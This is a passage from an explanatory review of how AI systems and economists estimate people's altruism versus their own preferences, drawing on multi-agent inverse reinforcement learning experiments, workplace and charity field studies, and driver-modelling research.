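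The errors in the partner's results are stronger evidence that several groups help, since they were 13 times larger when PORP learned from one pair rather than three. With three pairs, the AI stayed close to the ideal AI at every setting, including very kind ones, although none of the chefs it learned from was kind. With one pair, PORP was only somewhat better than MAMQL, so most of its advantage in this kitchen came from seeing the chefs with different partners. The direct method was too slow to include, so nobody knows whether one pair would have been enough for it here too.

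### A kind AI with the wrong idea of what its partner wants

When Villin and Dimitrakakis raised λ_AI for the AI that used MAMQL's estimates, its partner did no better, and sometimes did worse. λ_AI multiplies the AI's estimate of what its partner wants, so if that estimate is wrong, raising λ_AI makes the AI give more weight to the wrong goal.

This can happen even when the estimate fits Nadia's past behaviour perfectly. Suppose she dislikes cooking and does it only for the soup, but an assistant has concluded that she cooks for pleasure and gets nothing from the soup. A less devoted assistant would leave the soup alone, but one with a high λ_AI might give it away every morning so that she can cook again in the evening. She would then keep doing work she dislikes and lose the meal each time.

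More data from the same pair might not prevent such mistakes. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that in some two-player games, a learner that watches one fixed pair can remain unable to choose well, however long it watches.

MAMQL had previously done well in a version of *Overcooked* tested by Haynam and colleagues, where both players earned a reward of 10 whenever either delivered a soup. Since the two always wanted the same thing, a learner could confuse one player's wishes with the other's and still help both. In the later kitchen, the chefs enjoyed different jobs and felt a little ill will, so the same confusion did harm.

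A different weakness of copying the chefs was that the AI behaved the same way whatever the setting of λ_AI. On average, its actions were closer to the ideal AI's than MAMQL's were, with an error of 0.188 compared with 0.254, but its partner's results were further from the ideal. An AI can therefore act like a good partner most of the time and still fail at the moments that matter to the other person.

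### People made to fit the model

Both experiments used simulated people, though a later section describes a study of human players in a similar game. The simulated people chose by the logit rule, knew each other's own rewards and had the same λ towards everyone, as the methods assume. The results therefore show that the computation can recover rewards and altruism when the model is true, but not how wrong the estimates would be for people who care more about one partner than another, or who help because they enjoy being thanked.

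The random games were also unlikely to expose the gaps in the theorem's proof, because a computer drew each person's rewards at random. A test with flatmates who all like fresh air would be harder and closer to ordinary life.

The simulations also used a lot of data. A thousand recorded games of 1,000 steps contain a million moves for each position in the kitchen. Someone making one decision a minute for eight hours a day would need almost six years to make that many. In the smaller kitchen of 2025, the estimates of own rewards became accurate after a little over 100 recorded games, which is still more than 100,000 decisions.

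Finally, every learner had a complete description of how actions change the state of the game. An assistant in a real home would have to learn that too. *MA-UITD* presents a method that works from a fixed set of recordings, without such a description. When applied to animals foraging together, the method inferred different rewards for leaders and followers, but the paper does not claim that it finds the true rewards. The method also has no separate altruism weight, so an animal's estimated reward for staying near another could reflect what it wants for itself, concern for the other, or both.

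## What have field studies of workers, friends and donors found?

The simulated chefs acted only on their own reward and how they felt about their partner's reward. Real people have other motives for helping, which economists call social pressure (someone is watching), reciprocity (they hope for a favour in return), reputation (they want to look generous) and warm glow (they enjoy giving, whatever it achieves). An observer who sees only a person's effort and what the partner has at stake can mistake any of these motives for care.

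Field researchers have had some success in separating care for others from one rival motive at a time, by looking for a change in circumstances that would affect people with one motive but not people with the other. None of the studies described here recovers both a person's own reward and their altruism weight. In two of the three workplaces, behaviour that could have been taken for consideration depended on whether colleagues could watch.

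### Changing the pay but not the people

A change in pay can alter the stakes while the partners stay the same. Hjort (2014), in *Ethnic Divisions and Production in Firms*, studied such a change at a Kenyan plant where 924 workers packed roses in teams of three. A supplier sorted the flowers and passed them to two processors, who made them into bunches. In 2007 the plant paid the supplier an amount w for every rose the team finished, and paid each processor 2w for every rose that they finished themselves. Leaving aside the processor's effort, a supplier who gives a processor's reward a weight of λ acts as if each rose sent to that processor were worth

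w + λ × 2w = (1 + 2λ)·w.

The workers belonged to two rival political blocs, one led by the Kikuyu and the other by the Luo. They did not choose their teams. When someone went on leave, a worker returning from leave took the empty place, and supervisors filled places in the order people arrived that morning. Random assignment would have put 25.5 percent of teams entirely within one bloc, and the actual share in 2007 was 25.6 percent.

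Suppliers treated the two blocs differently. When neither processor came from the supplier's own bloc, the team produced 8 percent less than single-bloc teams, which cost the supplier money too. When only one did, that processor earned 24 percent more than the other.

In teams of Luo and Luhya, it made little difference who worked with whom. The Luhya are Bantu like the Kikuyu but were political allies of the Luo, so this is some evidence against the idea that people from the same bloc simply found it easier to work together. Two later events gave Hjort better evidence. After a disputed election in December 2007, violence between the blocs killed more than 1,200 people. The plant kept running, but the shortfall in teams with two processors from the other bloc nearly doubled.

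Then, in February 2008, the plant began paying the two processors for their combined output, so each rose earned w for both of them, whichever one finished it. The table shows what a rose was worth to a supplier who put weight λ_own on members of their own bloc and λ_other on members of the other bloc.

| Processors | Value of a rose under individual pay | Value of a rose under team pay |
|---|---|---|
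| Both from the supplier's bloc | (1 + 2λ_own)·w | (1 + 2λ_own)·w |
| Both from the other bloc | (1 + 2λ_other)·w | (1 + 2λ_other)·w |
| One from each | (1 + 2λ_own)·w or (1 + 2λ_other)·w, depending on who gets it | (1 + λ_own + λ_other)·w, whoever gets it |

Under the new pay rule, sending a rose to either processor paid both equally. If suppliers cared about what the processors earned, the rule should have closed the output gap between two processors from different blocs but not the gap between whole teams. The 30 percent gap between the two processors did disappear, while teams whose processors both came from a different bloc from the supplier still produced 16 percent less than single-bloc teams. Easier cooperation within a bloc would not explain why the new rule closed the gap between the two processors.

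Reciprocity might explain it, though. The workers lived on the farm and had plenty of chances to do each other favours after hours. A supplier who sent a processor extra roses in the hope of such a favour would also have stopped once the roses no longer raised that processor's pay. The suppliers' response to the change in pay is good evidence that they acted on what the processors earned, but it doesn't show why.

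### A change in care without its level

Even if care was the only motive, the data do not show how strong it was. Hjort explains in the online appendix that the two weights can't be identified separately because nobody observed suppliers working purely for their own benefit. The plant data include no equivalent of the worker's afternoon alone, when the stake is zero.

The appendix does recover a combination of the two weights. It looks at pairs of processors, one from each bloc, whose supplier went on leave and gave way to a supplier from the other bloc. The processors' own abilities cancel out of this comparison. What remains depends on the ratio

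(1 + 2λ_own) / (1 + 2λ_other)

and on how strongly output responds to effort. Suppose that output rises with the cube root of the supplier's effort and of the processor's. Hjort's estimates then put the ratio at about 1.22 before the violence and 1.35 during it. Many pairs of weights fit these figures. The table gives three, on Hjort's assumption that the violence did not change how suppliers felt about their own bloc.

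| λ_own | λ_other before the violence | λ_other during the violence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| 0.11 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

In the first row, suppliers are indifferent to their own bloc and spiteful towards the other. In the last row, they care about everyone, but less about the other bloc. An assistant that followed Harsanyi's rule and ignored ill will would treat the suppliers very differently depending on which description was right, and we can't tell that from the packing records. In all three rows, the weight on the other bloc fell. The assumption behind the rows is reasonable, since output in single-bloc teams did not change.

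The fall also seems to have lasted. Hjort found no sign that the larger gap between teams was shrinking in the nine months after the violence ended. If a value learner had estimated everyone's altruism weights in 2007, its estimates would have been out of date within weeks, and it could not have predicted the change from its earlier data.

### Who can see whom

In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) studied fruit pickers before and after a change in how they were paid. At first, pickers' pay depended on how their output compared with other people's, so anyone who picked faster reduced what the others earned. Later they earned a piece rate, a fixed amount per unit picked, and one person's speed no longer affected anyone else's pay. The average picker was at least 50 percent more productive under the piece rate.

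A simple version of relative pay shows why this looks like altruism. Suppose the farm divides a fixed sum among the pickers in proportion to what each one picks. If one picker earns an extra pound by speeding up, the others lose a pound between them. A picker who cares half as much about each colleague's pay as about their own will then treat the extra pound as worth only 50 pence. Under a piece rate, colleagues lose nothing, so the same picker values the pound in full and works harder. A selfish picker would respond to an extra pound in the same way under both schemes. An observer who assumed that pickers cared only about pay, effort and each other would therefore conclude from the 50 percent difference that they cared about each other a good deal.

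But a picker who held back out of care for the others would do so whether or not anyone was looking. Mas and Moretti (2006) report in *Peers at Work* that the fruit pickers held back only when they could monitor one another, and especially when working alongside friends. Mas and Moretti consider this inconsistent with altruism. It looks more like a truce, in which everyone works slowly as long as they can check that the others are too.

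This test could miss care that depends on reciprocity. Some people are considerate only towards those who are considerate to them, as Charness and Rabin's players seemed to be, and they may need to see their colleagues holding back before they do so themselves. In an open field, a picker who can see a colleague can usually be seen by that colleague too, so it is hard to separate the effect of seeing others from that of being seen.

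Supermarket checkouts make the separation possible, because a cashier may work behind one colleague and in front of another. Mas and Moretti used two years of scanner records from a national supermarket chain, which showed how many items each cashier scanned per second. The Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009) gives the sample as 394 cashiers in six stores. Shifts overlapped only partly, so a cashier's colleagues changed during the day, and Mas and Moretti compared each cashier's speed from one ten-minute period to the next.

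Mas and Moretti found that a cashier worked 1.7 percent faster when the colleagues on duty were 10 percent faster on average. They measured colleagues by their usual speed, not their speed at that moment, which avoids the reflection problem. They had to assume that fast cashiers did not tend to arrive just as the store became busy. The store's chain fixed its schedules two weeks ahead, and they found no cluster in the records of fast cashiers starting work just before a rush.

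Mas and Moretti used the layout of the registers to find out where the extra speed came from. Cashiers sped up when a fast colleague could see them, but not when they could see a fast colleague who could not see them. Mas and Moretti had considered whether enthusiasm was contagious, but cashiers would have had to see the fast colleague to catch it. When any colleague arrived, fast or slow, cashiers outside the newcomer's view even slowed down, as if they were leaving the queue to someone else.

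A slow cashier makes more work for the others, because customers who avoid the slow checkout join another queue. A cashier who wanted to spare colleagues this work would do so whether or not those colleagues were watching. Mas and Moretti conclude that cashiers wanted to avoid shame or reprisals. They also found that cashiers responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with theirs. This could be due to pressure, because a regular colleague has more chances to retaliate, or to care, because people may be fonder of colleagues they know well. The evidence from the sightlines is much harder to explain by care.

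Neither workplace study shows that the workers were indifferent to each other. Care adds the same amount to effort whether or not a colleague is looking, so cashiers who cared deeply about each other could have shown the same 1.7 percent. Mas and Moretti did rule out using the 1.7 percent to measure how much the cashiers cared about each other.

### Friends, strangers and favours in return

Hiding a choice from the person it affects is a way to test for reciprocity. Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009), in *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, ran online experiments among people who already knew each other. Participants divided money between themselves and named partners, who ranged from close friends to strangers. Only one of these decisions counted, and the participant and partner both learned which one it was in one version of the experiment but not in the other.

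A friend who never learns of a gift can't repay it, so the anonymous version should remove the hope of a return. Leider and colleagues divide giving into three parts:

- Baseline altruism is what people give to a random stranger.
- Directed altruism is the extra they give to a friend who will not find out. It raised giving by 52 percent.
- The prospect of future interaction is the extra they give when the friend will find out. It raised giving by a further 24 percent, in games where a gift was worth more to the friend than it cost the giver.

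Friends have good reason to trade favours of that kind, because if they take turns giving up $1 to bring the other $3, both come out ahead. In the 2007 version of the paper, Leider and colleagues report that their results fit this explanation, with friends rewarding generosity later on. The results did not fit two other explanations, that people gave to signal what kind of person they were or that they simply liked to repay kindness. Signalling is a form of concern for reputation, so the experiment also gives some evidence against that motive.

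The 52 percent is a difference in the amount of money given, not in λ. But it does mean that a method is wrong to assume one altruism weight for all partners, as Villin and Dimitrakakis's does, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose the liking for the task of the worker in the earlier example is a = 2, and the worker puts a weight of 0.5 on a friend's reward and 0.1 on a stranger's. An observer sees the worker once with the friend and once with the stranger, assumes a single λ, and divides the difference in effort by the difference in stakes.

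| Friend's stake | Stranger's stake | Effort with friend | Effort with stranger | Estimated λ | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The same person looks slightly spiteful in the first row and more devoted in the second than they are to anyone. Neither estimate lies between the two true weights. In general, for partners 1 and 2 with stakes e₁ and e₂, the observer will report

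(λ₂e₂ − λ₁e₁) / (e₂ − e₁),

which equals the true weight only if λ₁ and λ₂ are the same. The second row is probably the commoner mistake, since people often do the things that matter most to others for those they are closest to.

An observer can avoid the mistake by changing the stake while keeping the partner, as the Kenyan plant did when it changed its pay. Watching the worker alone would also help. The worker's effort when alone is 2, which gives a. The effort with each partner then gives the weight on that partner, which is (2.5 − 2)/1 = 0.5 for the friend in the first row and (2.3 − 2)/3 = 0.1 for the stranger. One afternoon alone would be enough for any number of partners, as long as a partner's presence changes only the stake. A worker who stays longer because they enjoy the friend's conversation would still seem more altruistic than they are.

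Leider and colleagues also found that generous people tend to have generous friends. A learner that watched one circle of friends could therefore misjudge how people outside it behave, even after allowing for the extra that friends give each other.

The participants themselves had trouble with part of this inference. They judged fairly well how much more a friend would give them than a stranger would, but ignored how generous that friend was to people in general. People can evidently know someone for years without learning that person's baseline altruism.

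### Giving to avoid saying no

Donors can feel pressure from a stranger they will never meet again. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) distinguished people who like to give from people who would rather not give but dislike refusing. They organised a door-to-door fundraiser near Chicago for two charities, a respected local children's hospital and an out-of-state charity little known there. The fundraiser covered 7,668 households, according to the trade magazine NonProfit PRO.

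Some households found a flyer on the doorknob giving the exact time of a fundraiser's visit, some found the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want a visit, and the rest had no warning. The flyer lets people decide whether to meet the fundraiser without changing how much good a donation does. People who are keen to give have a reason to be at home, while those who give only because refusing is unpleasant have a reason to be out.

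The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When it included the box, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, and DellaVigna and colleagues found that most of the fall was in donations under $10. A record of donations would not have shown how much of the money depended on people's dislike of saying no. Fundraisers may well have known about the dislike itself, and the magazine Nonprofit Quarterly (2011), which reported these figures, questioned what they added to common knowledge.

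DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated the discomfort in dollars. In the published version, refusing the fundraiser was as bad as losing $3.80 when the charity was in the same state and $1.40 when it was not. On average, the campaigns left the people they approached worse off. The percentages come directly from comparing households with and without flyers, but the dollar figures also depend on a model of how people decide to open the door and give, which the researchers fitted partly with data from a second field experiment.

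People felt more pressure to give to the charity they knew, and they may well have cared more about it too. So an observer can't correct for pressure by subtracting the same amount from every donation.

Between 58 and 72 percent of the giving remained when households could tick the box to opt out. Some of it presumably came from care for the children or others the charities helped, but people who enjoy giving would also have stayed at home to give, and some households may not have noticed the flyer. An assistant that learned only from doorstep donations could set up a monthly payment for a household that had just wanted the fundraiser to leave. In a summary of the study, DellaVigna and colleagues expect similar results for telephone appeals and charity auctions, but less so for appeals by post. A donation sent in reply to a letter is therefore better evidence of what the donor wants than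 one made at the door.

### The pleasure of having given

The economist James Andreoni called the satisfaction people get from the act of giving itself "warm glow". It belongs to a person's own reward, r, because it does not depend on how much better off anyone else becomes. A donor who cares about a charity's work is pleased when somebody else pays for it, while one who gives for the warm glow gets nothing from that person's gift.

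Researchers use this difference to test for warm glow. Suppose a donor has $100 and wants to keep half and have the charity receive the other half. The government then taxes the donor $10 and gives the money to the charity. A donor who cares only about what the charity receives will cut their gift from $50 to $40, so the donor and the charity still end up with $50 each. Economists call this complete crowding out. A donor who also enjoys giving will cut their gift by less, and Andreoni called this mixture of motives impure altruism.

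Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, point out a flaw in how researchers had applied the test. They usually measured crowding out at a single level of funding for the charity, but the result depends on that level, and many different mixtures of motives can produce the same result. An invented example shows how misleading one measurement can be. Suppose a donor with $100 maximises

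log(money kept) + log(charity's total) + 0.1 × log(own gift),

where the last term is a weak warm glow. The table shows what this donor does when other people give the charity nothing and when they give it $80.

| Given by others | Donor's gift | Cut in the gift for each further dollar the government transfers |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $52 | 96 cents |
| $80 | $25 | 64 cents |

The donor is the same in both cases, but when the charity already has plenty of money, another dollar makes less difference to its work, so the pleasure of giving accounts for more of the donor's reason to give. A researcher who measured only the first case would find almost complete crowding out and could easily conclude that the donor felt no warm glow, while one who measured only the second might conclude that warm glow was a strong motive.

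Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues therefore measured crowding out at different levels of giving by others. It fell as others gave more, as impure altruism predicts. In the 2014 version of the paper, they conclude that warm glow was weak in their experiment and that altruism largely explained why people gave. This is the most direct evidence for care among these studies, though it concerns gifts to a charity, not the treatment of a colleague or a friend. The researchers also had to control how much the charity received from everyone else, which an observer of ordinary life can rarely do.

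### Matching each motive to a test

No single test rules out every rival motive that could explain what looks like care. Hiding a gift from its recipient removes the hope of a favour in return, but the giver can still enjoy having given, which is known as warm glow. A flyer identifies people who dislike refusing, but it doesn't rule out warm glow either. The table compares someone who acts only out of care with someone who acts only on the rival motive.

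| Rival motive | What the observer changes | Response of someone who cares | Response of someone with the rival motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the task itself | How much the partner earns from their effort | Does more when the partner earns more | Carries on as before |
| Pressure from colleagues | Whether colleagues can see them | Carries on as before | Does less when out of sight |
| Hope of a favour in return | Whether the partner will find out who helped | Gives the same | Gives less if the partner won't find out |
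| Wish to look generous | Whether anyone at all will find out | Gives the same | Gives less in secret |
| Dislike of refusing | Whether they can avoid the request | Gives anyway | Avoids the request |
| Warm glow | Whether a tax on them pays for the same help | Cuts their own gift by the full amount of the tax | Cuts their own gift by less than the tax |

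## How do current AI systems estimate care for others?

AI systems that estimate how much people care about others usually take one of two shortcuts. Either the designers specify what people want for themselves and the system estimates only the weight they give to others, or the system learns a single reward that mixes the two. Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate both, but have tested their method only on simulated people.

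### Drivers who make room

Self-driving cars need to predict whether another driver will let them in. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses a person's concern for others as an angle, φ. A driver acts on

cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (other driver's reward).

Dividing by cos φ gives the formula for effective reward in a pair, with λ = tan φ. An angle of 0° therefore means indifference, 45° means λ = 1, and −45° means λ = −1.

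Schwarting and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of a US highway to learn the rewards that drivers pursue. For each driver, they then predicted the path that each possible angle would produce, and chose the angle whose path best matched the real one. In 92 merges, this cut the average squared error in predicted positions by 25 percent, compared with a model in which drivers treat each other as moving obstacles. Modelling drivers as purely selfish players in a game cut it by only 5 percent. Giving each driver one constant angle for the whole merge cut it by 18 percent, so some of the benefit came from letting the angle change during the merge.

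In one merge, a driver's estimated angle was selfish at first, became more generous as the driver dropped back to let another car in, and turned selfish again afterwards. Concern for a stranger is unlikely to rise and fall within seconds, and the driver may have just wanted to avoid a crash. An angle that can change from moment to moment probably also reflects motives that the learned rewards leave out. The method rated merging drivers as more competitive than the others, but they also had more to gain from going first. If the learned rewards understate that urgency, the method will wrongly attribute the drivers' hurry to ill will.

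Schwarting and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the angle unless the drivers affect each other. They simulated a driver with a true angle of 80°. The estimate was poor before the two cars interacted, settled on the right value while the cars competed for space, and drifted away from it afterwards.

Several later systems keep the angle but fix the rewards in advance. *SocialTraj* (2025) assumes the form of the reward and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find only the angle. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) uses set formulas to calculate each side's reward from how the two are moving, then computes the angle from those rewards. The formulas always give positive rewards, so the angle lies between 0° and 90° and nobody can come out as spiteful. The paper's reason is that nobody in the task could gain by making the other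 worse off, but spite in Russell's sense doesn't require such a gain.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone, including themselves. It also notes that drivers generally can't see one another's goals, so they can care only about each other's likely safety and comfort.

In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled drivers as self-interested and able to anticipate each other's moves, with no care for others. They fitted ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The model predicted new interactions better than a cooperative version did, by a small but statistically significant 0.32 metres.

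One of the ten parameters was how strongly a driver wanted to avoid a predicted conflict, and the recordings were not enough to identify its value. A considerate driver and one protecting their own car both slow down for the same conflict, so an observer who can't measure the wish to avoid a crash is unlikely to be able to measure how much the driver cares about others.

### Two groups of cooks

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether an AI could learn how altruistic a group is by watching its members play a game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to help more.

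Each participant played a simplified version of *Overcooked* in which two cooks work in separate kitchens and keep separate scores. A soup takes three onions and earns 10 points. The participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further to fetch any. The participant could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from their own soups. Participants did not know that the other cook was a bot. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

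In the first round, which lasted 60 seconds, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but may not be purely cultural. Women made up 78 percent of the White group and 52 percent of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour.

They then trained one AI agent on each group's play in that round, using 2,958 recordings that each ran from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of them, the participant gave the onion away. Inverse reinforcement learning assigned rewards to features of the game, such as having onions in one's own pot or the other cook having an onion. With the reward for onions in one's own pot set to 1, the reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the agent trained on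 Latino participants and 0.08 for the agent trained on White participants. The researchers also rearranged the kitchen in six ways, and the relative reward for sharing was higher for the agent trained on Latino participants in all six.

In the next test, the agents managed money instead of cooking. Each agent received an occasional salary, had unpredictable expenses, and could give money to a poorer agent one unit at a time. The researchers replaced "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has money" by hand and kept the values 0.27 and 0.08. The agent trained on data from Latino participants donated more often.

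The agents reused their learned rewards in a new task, but the result was almost guaranteed, because an agent that puts more value on the other player having money has more reason to give. No people played the donation game, so the experiment doesn't show whether people in the two groups would differ in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a study by Cronk in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when it drew on a local tradition of gift-giving.

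In a University of Washington summary, senior author Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could adapt a model to a culture in this way before releasing it there. Such a model could still misjudge most of its users. The two groups differed by 0.10 onions per soup on average, while the standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants. A person's group is therefore a poor predictor of how much they will share.

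### Why one partner was not enough

An experiment with one fixed partner can't show that the values of 0.27 and 0.08 are altruism weights, even though they look like them. In the first round, everyone was paired with the same bot in the same kitchen. Each onion saved the bot about the same walk, so the benefit of helping hardly varied. Some participants may have helped because they wanted the other cook to do well, and others because they liked answering calls for help.

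Moving the bot's onions closer to its stove would help separate these motives. Suppose a gift then saved the bot only a third as much walking. The 0.27 should fall to 0.09 if it was entirely care, and stay at 0.27 if it was entirely the pleasure of answering a call. Sharing took different amounts of effort in the six new kitchens, but only the AI agents cooked in them. If people had played there too, the researchers could have learned how much effort participants would spend on a gift, though not why.

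Another problem is that how altruistic people seem can depend on how others have treated them, as it did for Charness and Rabin's players. In the second round of the same experiment, participants moved to the less convenient kitchen, where a bot either gave them onions or never did. They then returned to the first kitchen for the third round. Those who had received help now shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first round, while the rest shared about as many as before. A learner trained on the third round would therefore have reached a different estimate of participants' altruism.

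### Mice that follow each other

Animal researchers face the same difficulty, and they can't ask their subjects. *MA-UITD* infers a separate reward for each animal from recordings of five pairs of mice. The mice earned a reward only when both went to the same place. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The researchers assumed that a mouse's reward depended on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mostly on their own position, while the followers' rose sharply when they were close to their partner.

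We can't tell from the recordings whether the mice cared about each other, because neither could earn a reward for its partner without earning one for itself. A follower may have stayed close only because the leader tended to go where the reward was. Rewarding only the leader some of the time would be a better test. The estimates are also rough. In simulated games with continuous movement, where the researchers knew the true rewards, the correlation between true and inferred rewards ranged from 0.34 to 0.83.

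### Asking people to compare

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much people care about it, which are also mixed together in behaviour. They assume that a society largely agrees on what its values mean, while groups within it weight them differently.

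One example has 15 simulated firefighters and two values, professionalism and saving lives at all costs. Given two courses of action, a firefighter chooses which is more professional, which does more to save lives and which they prefer overall. The program learns what each value means from the answers about that value, then uses the overall preferences to infer how much weight the firefighters give each one. It sorted the firefighters into four or five groups, and the weights for each group matched about 97 percent of its members' overall preferences. In a second example, with 28 simulated drivers who weighed achievement, safety and comfort, the weights matched 91 percent.

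These weights are not altruism weights, because a firefighter who puts saving lives first may care about the victims or may want to be a hero. But an assistant could ask similar questions about various pairs of films: which one the parent would enjoy more, which one the son would enjoy more, and which one to put on when they watch together. The answers would give separate evidence about each person's own reward and about the weight the parent gives to the son's reward.

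Watching the simulated people would have taught the program less, because in some runs it learned two groups whose different preferences led to exactly the same behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have used real data only in earlier work on one-off decisions, so it is unclear how well real people would answer so many questions about longer courses of action.

### Judging others by one's own tastes

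An observer estimating λ usually assumes that people know what others want. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, built artificial agents that don't know this. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to judge how well the others are doing. The researchers chose how much the agents would care about each other, so the paper doesn't estimate care from behaviour, but it suggests that such an estimate could be wrong if people judge others' welfare by their own preferences.

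In one of their games, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. The researchers made each apple worth 2 to two agents and 1 to the other three. Agents that judged others by their own rewards still divided the total more evenly than agents that could see everyone's true rewards, and produced about as much. With either method, though, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others.

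People may likewise assume that others value things as they do. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and each has an altruism weight (λ) of 0.5 towards the other. Ana assumes that an apple is worth 1 to Ben, so she would give up 0.5 for him to have one. Ben assumes that it is worth 2 to Ana, so he would give up 1. An observer who knew the true values would divide what each would give up by what the other would gain, and estimate λ as 0.25 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Ben would look four times as altruistic as Ana only because he likes apples more.

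The error can also hide care completely. A parent who loves horror might put on a horror film as a treat for a son who would rather watch a comedy. An observer who knew both their tastes would probably conclude that the parent was selfish.

### Language-model assistants in groups

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could learn a group's norms from its members' behaviour. The users were simulated, unlike the real players in the study Oliveira and colleagues published later. Each was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to be selfish, fair or altruistic. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

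The assistant, which also ran on GPT-4, used records of these games to write a policy for its own offers. When all the users had the same instruction, its offers closely matched theirs after a single revision. In groups where 80 percent of users were selfish and 20 percent altruistic, the assistant adopted a selfish policy in about 80 percent of runs and an altruistic one in the rest. It learned one policy per run rather than separate policies for different users.

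The assistant's learning also transferred poorly. When Fränken and colleagues replaced dollars with grams of medicine, an assistant that had learned to make selfish offers fell back towards its starting policy, which they had made altruistic. It had learned a rule for making offers that doesn't specify what players want or how much they care about each other. Someone in good health might keep money but give medicine away, while caring about the other player equally in both cases.

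Real players' offers in this game would not be enough to show how much they care about others either, because a selfish player may offer half the money to avoid a rejection. The dictator game removes that motive.

These tests used a 2023 model, so they are poor evidence of how well today's much more capable models can infer preferences, although greater capability does not remove an identification problem.

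None of the systems described here learned from a group chat or a shared account. A shared film account might not record who was in the room, and then an assistant could not tell the parent's evenings alone from evenings with the son. A group chat shows who is taking part and lets people give their reasons. If the parent writes that they are only watching horror for the son's sake, the assistant learns more than it would from another year of viewing history. But the son can read the chat too, and a parent who doesn't want him to feel guilty may write that they love horror.

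## What should an assistant do when behaviour does not settle the answer?

After observing years of film nights with the son, the assistant from the opening example still can't tell whether the parent enjoys horror films or watches them out of devotion to the son. It can look for better evidence, or it can act in a way that allows for both explanations.

### Asking

The simplest remedy is to ask the parent what they would watch alone. A question spoils nobody's evening.

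The assistant still has to interpret the answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that what a learner can infer from people's comparisons depends on how it assumes people make them. Suppose Nadia dislikes cooking (−2) but loves the soup she eats the next day (10). An assistant asks her to choose between two short clips, one of her making soup and one of her on an evening out worth 4. If she compares only what happens within the clips, she will pick the evening out. If she asks herself which was the better decision, she will count the next day's meal and pick the soup. An assistant that expected the first kind of answer and got the second would wrongly conclude that she loves cooking.

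Comparisons can also reveal the order of someone's preferences without revealing how strong they are. Suppose the parent would enjoy a comedy more, says the son would enjoy horror more, and chooses horror for the two of them. Those answers show that λ is above zero, but not whether it is 0.1 or 2. To find out, the assistant has to ask about trade-offs, such as how many dull evenings the parent would accept for one the son loves.

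Some people will have a reason to mislead the assistant. In the earlier example, option X was worth 5 to Ana and option Y was worth 6 to Ben. If Ana's mother knows that the assistant adds up only people's own rewards, she can falsely claim that she would enjoy X herself. Claiming a value of 1.5 is enough to make X win by 6.5 to 6. Someone else might hide how much they care from a partner who would take advantage of it.

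### Creating more revealing situations

The worker who puts in 2.5 with Ana could be selfish (λ = 0), moderately caring (λ = 0.5) or fully caring (λ = 1). These explanations predict efforts that are twice as far apart on a day with Ben, whose stake is 3, as on an afternoon alone. One day with Ben is therefore as informative as four afternoons alone, if effort is equally variable in both settings and the worker cares equally about Ana and Ben.

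An assistant that works alongside people can create new situations by changing what it does. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied a learner that announces how it will act, watches its partner respond, and uses the response to plan the next round. In one test, two simulated players moved a cart around a grid of 49 squares. Three squares held rewards, and only the partner knew which. The learner could unlock two doors at each step, which in effect gave its partner a new maze every round. After a few rounds, it helped much more effectively than a learner that had seen only the response to the first maze. Villin and Dimitrakakis liken this approach to their own method of watching people in different groups.

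Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis also prove that if the learner can create any environment and the partner always responds optimally, a single environment can reveal the reward function, up to a constant and a change of scale. Which environment does so depends on the reward function, so the learner must first guess the function and can then check that guess in one round.

Both players in that study want the same thing, so there is no altruism to measure. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) extends interactive learning to parties whose goals only partly agree, such as a self-driving car and a pedestrian. To learn λ, though, an assistant has to change what someone else stands to gain. For example, it could offer the son the horror film on his own tablet, so that he gets his film whatever the parent chooses. A parent who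 had chosen horror for the son's sake could then switch to a comedy, while one who likes horror would stay with it.

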